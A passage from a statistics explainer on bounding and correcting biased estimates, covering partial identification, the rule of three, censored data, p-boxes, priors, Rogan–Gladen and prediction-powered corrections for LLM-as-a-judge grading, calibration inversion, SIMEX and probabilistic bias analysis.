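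Some assumptions sound informative but do not narrow the bounds. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) consider researchers who use language models to classify documents, for instance to estimate what share are complaints. A researcher might ask several models, or ask one model repeatedly, in the hope that the errors will cancel. But the same answers could come from many complaints that the models often miss, or from few complaints and many false alarms. If the errors can depend on one another in any way, the share could be anything from 0 to 1, even if we assume that the models tend to give complaints higher scores than other documents. Chen and colleagues find that narrowing this range requires outside evidence on how the models' scores relate to the truth.

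Language models can also help narrow a range. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) treats a model's imperfect measurement of a missing outcome as a "shadow variable". Such a variable must be related to the outcome but, among cases with the same outcome, unrelated to whether the outcome is missing. In a customer-service experiment, simple measurements of this kind reduced the average width of the range by about 89%. The experiment was partly synthetic, so it does not show how much other researchers would gain or how often the shadow-variable assumption holds in practice.

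Better data can also narrow the range, with fewer assumptions. If the team scores half of the unscored cases, the range shrinks to 10 percentage points whatever the scores are. If it picks those cases at random and 40% of them succeed, it can estimate the overall rate as 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 64%.

Worst-case bounds belong in a report even when added assumptions give a narrower range, because a reader who sees only the narrow range can't tell how much of the precision comes from the data. The usual complaint is that the bounds are too wide to use. The statistician William Cochran proposed a related calculation with two colleagues in 1954 and later dismissed the resulting values as too large to be useful. Manski argues that researchers who get a wide range should accept weaker conclusions than they would like. Cochran's complaint is still a good reason to look for defensible assumptions that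 would narrow the range.

### Sampling error at the ends of the range

With a finite sample, the two ends of the range are estimates. The lower end is the share of all cases scored as successes, and the upper end is that share plus the share without a score. Both are proportions, so with 1,000 randomly chosen cases, the standard error is √(0.56 × 0.44/1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, for the lower end of 56% and √(0.76 × 0.24/1,000), or 1.4 percentage points, for the upper end of 76%.

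The obvious 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimated lower bound to 1.96 standard errors above the estimated upper bound. In large samples, it contains the whole identified range at least 95% of the time. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, pointed out that an analyst may only want to cover the true value. If the range is wide, the true value can be close to at most one bound. If it is near the lower bound, for example, the interval can miss it by starting too high but will almost never stop below it. The analyst can therefore allow a 5% chance of error at each end instead of 2.5%, which reduces the multiplier from 1.96 to 1.645.

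| Cases in the sample | 95% interval for the whole range | 95% interval for the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46.3–84.4% | 47.8–83.0% |
| 1,000 | 52.9–78.6% | 53.4–78.2% |
| 10,000 | 55.0–76.8% | 55.2–76.7% |
| Unlimited | 56–76% | 56–76% |

The two intervals differ little here, but a report should specify which one it gives. In both cases, the missing scores account for most of the width once the sample reaches 1,000.

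The smaller multiplier fails if the identified range is short compared with the sampling error. When hardly any cases are missing, the true value is close to both ends, so the interval can miss it in either direction and coverage can fall to 90%. The interval would even be shorter than the ordinary one for complete data, which makes no sense. Imbens and Manski therefore use the multiplier c that solves

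Φ(c + D/s) − Φ(−c) = 0.95

where D is the estimated width of the identified range and s is the larger of the two standard errors. The multiplier is 1.96 when D is zero, about 1.68 when D is one standard error, and practically 1.645 from two standard errors upwards.

In *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, Stoye (2009) found that Imbens and Manski's (2004) general result implicitly assumes that the estimated distance between the bounds is unusually accurate when the true distance is close to zero. In an earlier draft, Stoye (2007) showed that missing data satisfy this condition. If no cases in the population are missing, none can be missing in the sample, so the estimated distance is exactly zero. The condition can fail when the bounds are estimated separately, such as a floor from one survey and a ceiling from another. Stoye constructed a different interval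 for such cases. It is empty if the estimated floor is far above the estimated ceiling, a sign that the assumptions behind the two bounds may conflict. This interval does not correct the separate bias that arises when an analyst keeps only the tightest of several estimated bounds.

### Zero successes in thirty trials

A series of trials with no successes also gives a bound. If each of 30 independent trials succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)³⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

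(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for n trials the limit is close to 3/n, which gives 10% for 30 trials. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and apply it to side effects that no participant in a study had. The 95% level is only a convention, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that also works at other levels. For 30 trials, the 99% limit is 14%.

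If the upper limit on a rate is 10%, the true rate could still be one in a million, or zero, so the limit is not an estimate of the rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance favours the rule of three for assigning frequencies to side effects that appear only after a drug is on sale, and that this can make some of them seem more common than they are. If a company tested the drug on 300 people, the rule gives 1% for every side effect that did not occur in the trial, however rare it is. As with any confidence interval, a 95% limit does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below it.

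The limit also depends on how the trials were run. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If a test detects only half of the successes, the 9.5% limit applies to detected successes, and the limit on the real rate is 19%. Dependence between trials can raise the limit even more. If the 30 trials are ten attempts at each of three tasks, and the result depends entirely on the task, there are only three independent trials and the limit is 63%.

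### Censored observations

When a single case in a dataset supplies only a bound, as with the patient who outlived her study, statisticians call it censored.

Suppose a study follows ten patients for six years each. Six die, after 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 years, and four are alive at the end. Dropping the survivors gives a mean survival time of 3.0 years, which is far too low because it leaves out the patients who lived longest. (The same bias arises when researchers time people on a task and discard the failed attempts.) Entering six years for each survivor gives a mean of 4.2 years, which is a valid lower bound on the mean for these ten patients but too low as an estimate.

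A survival likelihood treats each death as an exact survival time and each survivor's follow-up as a lower bound. Suppose the risk of death is constant at h per year. A death at time t contributes he^(−ht) to the likelihood, the probability density of dying at that time. A survivor contributes e^(−6h), the probability of living beyond six years. The patients lived 42 years in total during the study, so the product of all ten terms is h⁶e^(−42h). This is largest at h = 6/42, which gives a mean survival time of 42/6, or 7.0 years. Survivors count towards the time at risk without needing an assumed date of death. The estimate depends on the assumption of constant risk, which the study has no data to test beyond its sixth year.

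Chemists have the reverse problem, because their instruments cannot measure concentrations below a detection limit. Excluding these "non-detects" generally makes the average too high. According to *Administrative Censoring in Ecological Analyses of Autism and a Bayesian Solution*, the harm may be negligible if few values fall below the limit and the limit is low compared with most of the measurements. Environmental chemists have usually replaced each non-detect with a fraction of the limit, such as one half. Helsel (2006), in *Fabricating data*, concludes from two decades of research that this practice gives poor estimates. It can hide real differences and trends or create false ones.

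Replacing values below the detection limit with the limit itself always makes the average too high, but replacing them with half the limit can make it too high or too low. Suppose the natural logarithm of a concentration is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If 10% of the values are below the limit, replacing them with half the limit makes the geometric mean about 2% too low. If 70% are below it, the geometric mean is about 26% too high. An analyst who doesn't know the distribution can't tell whether the result is too high or too low.

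Lubin, Colt and colleagues (2004), in *Epidemiologic Evaluation of Measurement Data in the Presence of Detection Limits*, compared several methods using simulations and measurements of pesticides in carpet dust from 478 people's homes. In the simulations, substituting half the limit could bias the results unless only 5–10% of the values were below it. In the dust samples, the share of values below the limit or known only within an interval ranged from 26% to 67%, depending on the pesticide. To use these values without inventing numbers, they fitted a Tobit model, which maximises

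log-likelihood = Σ log f(zᵢ) + Σ log[F(Uᵢ) − F(Lᵢ)]

The first sum covers the measured values zᵢ, and f is their probability density. The second covers values known only to lie between Lᵢ and Uᵢ, and F(x) is the probability of a value below x. For an ordinary non-detect, Lᵢ is zero and Uᵢ is the detection limit. The same formula handles the samples in which another compound partly masked the pesticide and the laboratory could say only that the concentration lay between two positive values.

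Lubin and colleagues found that treating a home for termites was associated with a 3.7-fold increase in the insecticide α-chlordane in its dust when they used a Tobit model, but only a 2.6-fold increase when they substituted half the detection limit for values below it. Substitution also made the confidence intervals too narrow, because it treated the substituted values as measurements.

The Tobit model assumes that one distribution describes the values on both sides of the limit. Analysts can check the distribution's shape only where they have measurements, so the estimate depends more on the assumption as the share of non-detects grows. In one set of simulations, *Multiple linear regression modeling with values below a lower limit of quantification* found that Tobit regression had little bias across a wide range of censoring levels but did notably worse when the censored share was high.

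### Multiplying bounds

Many proxy estimates are products of several inputs. If three factors are each known only to lie between 1 and 10, their product lies between 1 and 1,000. An analyst who finds this range too wide might give each factor a probability distribution, draw random values and report the middle 90% of the products. A common choice is the log-uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to equal ratios, so a value between 1 and 2 is as likely as one between 5 and 10. With three independent log-uniform factors, the 90% interval runs from about 5 to 214.

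The base-10 logarithm of each factor is uniform between 0 and 1, so the logarithm of the product is the sum of three such numbers. The probability that the sum is below x is x³/6 for x up to 1. This equals 5% at x = 0.67, so the lower end of the interval is 10^0.67, or 4.7. By symmetry, the upper end is 10^2.33, or 214.

The analyst has learned nothing new about the factors, so the interval is narrower only because the analyst added assumptions and left out the most extreme 10% of the products. Other assumptions give quite different intervals.

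| What the analyst assumes about the three factors | Range for the product |
|---|---|
| Each lies between 1 and 10 | 1 to 1,000 |
| Log-uniform, and all three always equal | 1.4 to 708 (90% interval) |
| Log-uniform and independent | 4.7 to 214 (90% interval) |
| Uniform and independent | 17 to 490 (90% interval) |

Most of the narrowing in the log-uniform case comes from the factors' independence, which makes it unlikely that all three are high or all three low. The effect grows with the number of factors. With ten, the bounds span ten orders of magnitude, but the 90% interval spans only about three.

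If each factor is really 6, well within its range, the product is 216, which is outside the interval. Assuming independence would also be wrong if one unknown influence affected several factors, or if one person estimated them all and tended to guess high.

### Point values in the Drake equation

Replacing each range with a single value hides the uncertainty altogether. The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying factors such as the rate at which stars form and the share of suitable planets on which life arises. Astronomers know the rate of star formation fairly well, but estimates of how often life arises differ by many orders of magnitude. Researchers who insert a best guess for each factor often get a large number of civilisations, which makes it puzzling that nobody has detected one (the Fermi paradox).

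*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses a simplified example to show how point values help create the paradox. Nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2, multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star. If every factor takes its midpoint value of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have about 100 civilisations on average, and the probability of having none would be e^(−100), or about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if one draws each factor independently from a uniform distribution over that range, about 21% of the simulated galaxies are empty.

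The average number of civilisations is still 100 in the second calculation, but half of the combinations of factors give an expected number below about 9. A few combinations that produce thousands of civilisations pull the average up. The point values therefore give the right average but almost entirely hide the chance of an empty galaxy. When Sandberg and colleagues used distributions meant to reflect actual scientific uncertainty, they found a substantial probability that there is no other intelligent life in the observable universe.

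The figure of 21% has the same weakness as the interval from 5 to 214, since both depend on assuming independence and uniform distributions. The bounds alone imply only that the expected number of civilisations is between 0 and 51,200. But the argument requires only a reasonable set of distributions under which an empty galaxy would not be very surprising, rather than an exact probability.

### Probability boxes

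An analyst who knows more than the bounds but less than the full distribution can use a probability box, or p-box. A cumulative distribution curve shows the probability that a quantity is at or below each value. A p-box consists of two such curves, and the analyst claims only that the true curve lies between them. Manski's bound for missing outcomes is an example. If 20% of incomes are missing, the two curves are 20 percentage points apart at every income within the possible range, because anywhere from none to all of the missing incomes could be at or below it.

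Suppose the analyst can also defend the claim that each of the three factors, already bounded at 10, has at least a 90% chance of being 3 or less. The product can exceed 27 only if at least one factor exceeds 3, and the probability of that is at most 10% + 10% + 10%, or 30%, however the factors are related. The product can exceed 90 only if at least two factors exceed 3, and it can exceed 300 only if all three do.

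| Value | Least probability that the product is at or below it, with any dependence | Least probability if the factors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 70% | 73% |
| 90 | 85% | 97% |
| 300 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

An analyst who wants a limit that holds with at least 90% probability can therefore report a limit of 300 without assuming anything about dependence, or 90 by assuming independence. Both limits are far below 1,000, and neither requires choosing the shape of a distribution. Manski traces the mathematics of unknown dependence to the logician George Boole, whose idea Maurice Fréchet formalised in 1951.

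P-boxes have the drawback of giving a range of possible averages instead of one best estimate. Their results also depend on the input probabilities, and the 90% claim about each factor could be too precise.

### Priors and decisions

A Bayesian would object that neither a range nor a p-box is enough to act on, because making a decision requires weighing the possible outcomes by their probabilities. Anyone who refuses to state those probabilities may be hiding the ones their choice relies on. In the example of the unscored cases, the team could meet this objection by choosing a prior for λ, a distribution that describes how plausible each value is before the team sees the data.

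New data normally outweigh the prior as they accumulate, but if the scored cases contain no information about λ, its prior matters as much after a million cases as after a hundred. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) shows more generally that prior information about such a quantity continues to affect the result however large the sample.

The prior also narrows the reported interval. With unlimited data and a uniform prior on λ, the 95% credible interval for the overall rate is 56.5% to 75.5%. If the true rate is 56.2%, this interval never contains it. Moon and Schorfheide proved in 2012 that in large samples such intervals lie inside the identified range, so they are too narrow by the standard of confidence intervals. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes this general result. A more confident prior narrows the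 interval further. A team that is sure λ lies between 60% and 80% would report an overall rate of 68% to 72%.

The team should therefore state its prior and show what happens when it changes. Suppose adopting the system is worthwhile only if its overall success rate exceeds some threshold. Whatever λ is, the team should adopt the system if the threshold is 50% and reject it if the threshold is 80%, so neither case requires a prior. With a threshold of 65%, adoption is worthwhile only if λ exceeds 45%. A uniform prior gives an average overall rate of 66%, so the team would adopt the system, but a prior with an average λ of 30% gives 62%, so the team would reject it. Reporting both results shows readers that the decision depends on the unscored cases.

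Some decision rules don't need a prior. Manski recommends minimax regret, which selects the option with the smallest worst-case loss relative to the best choice in hindsight. Suppose the loss is proportional to the distance between the true rate and the 65% threshold. The largest possible loss from adopting the system is then 9 points, if the rate is 56%, and the largest from rejecting it is 11, if the rate is 76%. The rule therefore favours adoption, but only because it allows for the extreme possibility that every unscored case succeeded. If the team assumes that unscored cases succeed no more often than scored ones, the overall rate is at most 70%, the largest possible loss from rejection falls to 5 points, and the rule favours rejection.

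## Correcting for bias and counting the uncertainty of the correction

Worst-case ranges are wide because they assume almost nothing about the missing information. An analyst who knows something about the size of a bias can correct for it instead. Under JCGM's *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), the analyst should correct the result for every recognised systematic effect large enough to matter, and include the uncertainty of the correction in the uncertainty of the result. The squares of independent uncertainties add, so the interval usually widens after a correction.

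The right method depends on what the analyst knows about the bias.

| What the analyst has | Method | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A validation sample | Rogan–Gladen correction or prediction-powered inference | The checked cases differ from the rest |
| A calibration curve | Inverting the curve | The curve is nearly flat, or the new case lies outside its range |
| The size of the random measurement noise | SIMEX | The assumed noise or the extrapolation is wrong |
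| Only judgement about the bias | Probabilistic bias analysis | The judgement is too confident |

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Suppose an automatic grader marks a system's answers to 10,000 tasks and passes 60% of them. Its sensitivity (Se), the share of correct answers that it passes, is 0.90. Its specificity (Sp), the share of wrong answers that it fails, is 0.80, so it passes a fifth of the wrong answers. If θ is the true share of correct answers, the expected pass rate is

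p = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for θ gives the estimator that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for working out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

θ = (p + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1) = (0.60 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.40/0.70 = 57%

This grader's pass rate is too high when fewer than two thirds of the answers are correct and too low when more than two thirds are. At exactly two thirds, the grader wrongly passes as many answers as it wrongly fails. An analyst therefore needs a rough idea of the true rate to know the direction of a grader's bias.

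The result is sensitive to the error rates. The corrected rate is 50% if the specificity is 0.70 instead of 0.80, and 62.5% if it is 0.90. Sampling error on the 60% is only about 1 percentage point either way. The formula can also give impossible values. A pass rate of 15%, for example, gives a corrected rate of −7%, which would suggest that the assumed specificity is wrong for these answers.

Analysts normally estimate sensitivity and specificity from a validation sample, so both have sampling errors of their own. With n graded answers and a validation sample of m₁ correct and m₀ wrong answers, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

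[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

If people check 200 randomly chosen answers and find 114 correct, the corrected estimate is 57% ± 7.0 points. The 10,000 automatic grades account for only about 4% of the variance, so automatically grading another 10,000 answers would barely narrow the interval.

The 200 human checks alone would give 57% ± 6.9 points, so the automatic grader contributed nothing in this example. The corrected estimate has a larger typical error than the raw pass rate, 3.6 points against 2.9, because the uncertainty in the correction is larger than the bias it removes. But the raw rate's 95% interval, 60% ± 1 point, would almost never contain the true value. An analyst who needs only a rough number could defend using the raw rate, but one who needs a valid interval could do so only if the interval allowed for the bias.

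### Language models as graders

Many AI developers use one language model to grade the answers of another, and they often report the raw pass rate. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, using 1,000 graded answers and a validation sample of 200. They varied the true accuracy of the graded model from 0 to 100%. The usual 95% interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values, while an interval based on the Rogan–Gladen correction contained it close to 95% of the time across the whole range.

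Lee and colleagues also tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models answered better. A language model judged the same pairs of answers, and a tenth of the human votes were used to measure its errors. The intervals for six models' win rates contained the true rate in 95–99% of random splits, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

If a grader is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, their formulas imply that it must be at least 85% accurate for the Rogan–Gladen estimate to beat a simple average of the same number of human labels. None of the seven language models they examined on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but a small commercial model was good enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

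The denominator of the correction, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The variance of the corrected rate grows as 1/J², and a small J also magnifies any error in the assumed sensitivity or specificity. Suppose a grader passes 50% of answers and has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.60, so J is 0.2. The corrected rate is 50%. If the specificity is really 0.55, the true rate is 33%, and if it is 0.65, the true rate is 60%.

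Such mistakes are likely when an evaluator measures a grader's error rates on one model's answers and reuses those rates for another model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject test. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. One grader had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's.

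| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight, separate samples | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Applying the same error rates to both models more than doubled the error of the raw comparison and produced an interval that strongly favoured the wrong model. Measuring the rates separately for each model gave an interval that reflected the uncertainty but was too wide to be useful. The last method, explained in the next part, correctly identified the better model but overestimated its lead.

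Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between them, all with confidence intervals. If J is low or the difference is large, the evaluator should make a weaker claim. But reassuring results on these checks do not guarantee a good estimate. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

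### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the average error directly, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The proxy can be a yes-or-no grade, a numerical score or any other prediction. If f is the proxy and Y is the true value, the estimate is

average of f over the N unchecked cases + average of (Y − f) over the n checked cases

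The second average estimates the correction. If people choose the checked cases at random, the two parts are independent and their variances add:

variance = Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

Suppose 10,000 yes-or-no proxy scores average 0.60. People check 200 other cases and find that the true values average 0.05 lower than the proxy scores, with the differences having a standard deviation of 0.45. The corrected estimate is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. Its standard error is √(0.24/10,000 + 0.2025/200), or 0.032, so the 95% interval is 0.55 ± 0.06. The interval from the proxy scores alone, 0.60 ± 0.01, is about six times narrower and excludes the corrected estimate.

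Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the checked cases. With unlimited proxy scores, the interval would still be 0.55 ± 0.06. The team would need to check about 860 cases to halve its width.

Proxy scores improve the estimate only if they follow the truth closely enough. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) show in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that when the checked cases are a small fraction of the total, the method gives a more precise estimate than the checked cases alone only if the variance of the proxy score f is less than twice its covariance with the true value Y. A proxy that varies a lot for reasons unrelated to the truth makes the estimate less precise.

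*PPI++* (2023) deals with this problem by multiplying the proxy scores by a weight, λ, in both parts of the formula. Setting λ = 1 gives the original estimate, and setting λ = 0 removes the proxy. The software sets λ to minimise the estimated variance, so in large samples the result is essentially never less precise than either. The next table continues the example, assuming that the proxy scores of the checked cases also average 0.60.

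| Method | Estimate | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy scores alone | 0.60 | 0.010 |
| The 200 checked cases alone | 0.55 | 0.069 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.55 | 0.063 |
| The same with the best weight, λ = 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.056 |

The tuned version is as precise as about 300 checked cases would be without a proxy. That is a useful saving if human checks are expensive, but much less than one might expect from the 10,000 proxy scores.

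Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, provided the checked cases are a random subset. For the grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.80, their formula gives a margin of 5.3 points instead of 7.0 from the same 200 checks. They also show that for yes-or-no grades, prediction-powered inference with the best weight has the lowest large-sample variance possible without further assumptions.

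### When the checked cases are unlike the rest

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the proxy's average error is the same in the checked and unchecked cases, while the Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that its sensitivity and specificity are the same. If the share of correct answers differs between the two groups, at most one of these assumptions can hold, unless the proxy makes no errors.

Suppose the team checked the grader on an older, harder set of tasks where only 30% of the answers were correct. The grader would have passed 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.20, or 41% of them, and overestimated the true rate by 11 points. Prediction-powered inference would subtract those 11 points from the new 60% and give 49%. The true rate is 57%, which Rogan–Gladen still recovers because the grader's error rates have not changed. Lee and colleagues compared five estimates in simulations where the true accuracy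 differed between the validation sample and the test, and only the Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased.

Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice when a random sample of the cases in question has been labelled. When the labels come from elsewhere, Rogan–Gladen has an advantage only if the error rates carry over, and Fiedler's results suggest they may not. Harder tasks may also produce wrong answers that are more difficult to spot, which would lower the grader's specificity.

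Both methods fail if people select the cases to check for reasons related to the proxy's errors. Meng's identity for non-random samples applies here, with Y − f as the variable. In the example with 200 checks and 10,000 proxy scores, a correlation of only 0.02 between being checked and the value of Y − f would shift the estimate by about 0.06, as much as the margin of error. A team that mainly reviews answers that users complained about could easily exceed that correlation. If the chance of being checked depends only on recorded characteristics, such as the type of task, the team can weight the checked cases to compensate, but weighting on those characteristics can't remove a dependence on the true outcome itself.

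Song and colleagues showed this with data on 46,418 locations, where they had both actual house prices and prices predicted from satellite images. They made locations with expensive houses 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to have their actual price treated as known, then estimated how price related to income and other variables. Every method gave biased results, including the ordinary analysis that ignored the predictions.

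Using the same cases to train the proxy and to correct it can make the reported intervals unreliable. A model usually fits its training cases better than new ones, so its errors on them look too small. In the worst setting tested, nominal 90% intervals for three of the four quantities had coverage of only 47–54%. When the proxy was trained on a separate set of 1,000 cases, coverage was between 88% and 97%. The equivalent mistake with a language model grader is to adjust its instructions until it agrees with the human labels and then measure its error rates on those same labels.

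### Inverting a calibration curve

When the proxy and the target are on different scales, as with isotope ratios and temperatures, the analyst needs a calibration curve. The usual approach is to collect cases with known target values E and proxy readings P, and fit

P = a + bE + noise

For a new reading P₀, the estimated target value is (P₀ − a)/b. If the scatter around the line has standard deviation σ, an approximate 95% interval for one new case is

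(P₀ − a)/b ± 1.96σ/|b|

Dividing by the slope b converts the scatter from units of the proxy to units of the target. If shells scatter around the line by 0.2 per mil (an invented figure), Urey's slope of 0.18 per mil per degree gives an interval of ± 2.2 °C. If the slope were half as steep, the same scatter would give ± 4.4 °C. As the slope approaches zero, the interval widens without limit, because a given reading becomes compatible with any temperature. This matters for the calibration curve in "Estimating the size of undisclosed language models", which converts test results into the size of a language model.

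A larger calibration set helps surprisingly little, because this is a prediction interval and more data do not reduce the scatter of individual shells. A fuller formula replaces σ/|b| with

(σ/|b|) × √(1 + 1/n + (E₀ − Ē)²/Σ(Eᵢ − Ē)²)

where n is the number of calibration cases, Ē is their average target value and E₀ is the estimate for the new case. (With few cases, a slightly larger multiplier than 1.96 is also necessary.) With 30 shells spread evenly between 0 and 25 °C, the margin in the middle of the range is 2.3 °C. With 500, it is 2.2 °C. To narrow the interval substantially, the analyst has to explain some of the scatter, for example by measuring the seawater as well.

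Analysts sometimes avoid the inversion by regressing the target on the proxy, but this pulls every estimate towards the average of the calibration cases. If the proxy and the target share half their variance, a reading that the inverted curve places 10 degrees above the average comes out only 5 degrees above it. This adjustment is reasonable if the new case comes from the same population as the calibration cases, but misleading for an ancient sea that was much warmer than today's.

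The last term under the square root increases the margin only modestly outside the calibrated range. At 30 °C, the margin is 2.5 °C instead of 2.3 °C. The greater danger is that the line bends, because the formula assumes it stays straight. If the slope is actually half as steep above 25 °C, a shell that grew at 35 °C would give a reading that the line converts to 30 °C, with an interval from about 27.5 to 32.5 °C. That interval misses the true value by 2.5 °C, and the analyst could not have detected the bend from the calibration data.

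The scatter also has to be measured in cases like the ones the analyst wants to estimate. Measurements from animals raised in tanks, where only the temperature varies, will scatter less than measurements from animals in the sea, where food and water chemistry vary too. An interval based on the tank experiment alone would be too narrow for a fossil.

### Removing known noise with SIMEX

Random measurement error usually averages out, but it can create a bias when the noisy measurement is an input to a regression. Suppose each additional hour of study raises a test score by 1 point, and researchers estimate this effect by regressing scores on the hours students report. The true hours have a variance of 4, and students' imperfect memory adds noise with a variance of 2. The noise spreads the students out along the horizontal axis without changing their scores, so the fitted line is too flat. Its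 slope is 4/(4 + 2), or 0.67, no matter how many students take part.

If researchers know how large the noise is, they can use simulation–extrapolation (SIMEX), which John Cook and Leonard Stefanski introduced in 1994. SIMEX involves adding more noise in controlled amounts and observing how the estimate changes.

1. Add artificial noise to the recorded hours, with a variance equal to a multiple k of the original noise variance, and refit the line. Repeat this many times and average the slopes.
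2. Do the same for several values of k, such as 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.
3. Fit a curve to the average slopes as a function of k.
4. Extend the curve back to k = −1, where the total noise variance, 2 × (1 + k), would be zero.

| Multiple of noise added (k) | Total noise variance | Average slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the data as recorded) | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 0.44 |
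| 2 | 6 | 0.40 |

The estimate then depends on the curve chosen in step 3. A straight line through these five points reaches 0.78 at k = −1, and a quadratic reaches 0.90. Only a curve of the form 4/(4 + 2(1 + k)) recovers the true slope of 1. In this simple case the researchers could derive that curve, or just divide 0.67 by 4/6, and would not need SIMEX. The method is useful for more complicated models that have no such formula, but then the researchers don't know the right curve. A quadratic is a common choice, and in this example it removes about 70% of the bias.

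The result also depends on the assumed noise variance. Even with the right curve, the slope is 0.80 if the researchers assume a variance of 1 instead of 2, and 1.33 if they assume 3. They should therefore repeat the calculation over a plausible range of variances and report how much the slope changes.

SIMEX removes only the distortion that random noise causes. If every student overstates their study time by two hours, adding more noise will not reveal that error. "Estimating how long a task AI agents can complete" reports results from applying SIMEX to noisy human task times.

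### Probabilistic bias analysis

When no validation sample or calibration data exist and the analyst has only an informed opinion about the bias, the analyst can use probabilistic bias analysis to include that opinion in the interval. The analyst writes a formula for the bias, as in the Rogan–Gladen correction, and gives each unknown a probability distribution. A computer then draws a value for each unknown, corrects the estimate, adds a random draw for sampling error and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the corrected estimates is called a simulation interval.

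Suppose nobody has measured the specificity of the grader with a 60% pass rate and a sensitivity of 0.90. If the analyst judges that any specificity between 0.70 and 0.90 is equally likely, the simulation interval for the true rate is about 50% to 62%. The GUM permits this use of judgement and offers a shortcut. If an analyst knows only that a quantity lies within ±a of some value, the GUM treats all values in that range as equally likely, which gives a standard uncertainty of a/√3. For the specificity, that is 0.10/√3, or 0.058, which gives a true rate of 57% ± 7 points.

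In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, most infected Americans never took a test. In *Substantial Underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 Infection in the United States* (2020), Wu, Mertens and colleagues started from the 721,245 cases confirmed by 18 April 2020 and corrected for both missing and inaccurate tests. They used the studies then available to assign distributions to the accuracy of the tests and to how common infection was among untested people. Their central estimate was about 6.5 million infections, nine times the confirmed count, with a range of 3 to 20 times. They attributed 86% of the gap to people who had not been tested and 14% to inaccurate tests.

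The range from 3 to 20 is wide, but a conventional analysis would have reported no uncertainty at all, because the confirmed count had no sampling error. Phillips and LaPole made this point in *Quantifying Errors Without Random Sampling* (2003). They applied simulation to an official estimate of 76 million cases of foodborne illness a year in the United States, which depended heavily on assumptions about how many cases go unreported.

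The method can also show whether more data would help. In *Multiple-Bias Modelling for Analysis of Observational Data* (2005), Sander Greenland reanalysed studies of magnetic fields in homes and childhood leukaemia, using probability distributions for several biases at once. He concluded that conventional studies done after the early 1990s added less and less information, because uncertainty about bias had become larger than sampling error.

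### Are the priors arbitrary?

One objection is that the analyst invents these distributions. The data often cannot confirm or refute them, so two analysts may get different intervals from the same data. An analyst who wants a particular answer can also choose a distribution that produces it.

But leaving out a bias, or any other error, assumes that it is exactly zero, which is also a prior. For the grader, that means assuming either that it makes no mistakes or that its two kinds of mistake cancel exactly.

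| Assumption about the grader's specificity | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| None stated, and the raw pass rate reported | 59% to 61% |
| Most likely 0.80, with the probability falling steadily to zero at 0.70 and 0.90 | About 52% to 61% |
| Equally likely anywhere from 0.70 to 0.90 | About 50% to 62% |

The two stated distributions differ much less from each other than either does from the conventional interval. This won't always be true. The limits of 0.70 and 0.90 matter more here than the shape between them. The experiments on overprecision suggest that people tend to set such limits too close together, so it is sensible to begin with the widest limits an informed critic would accept.

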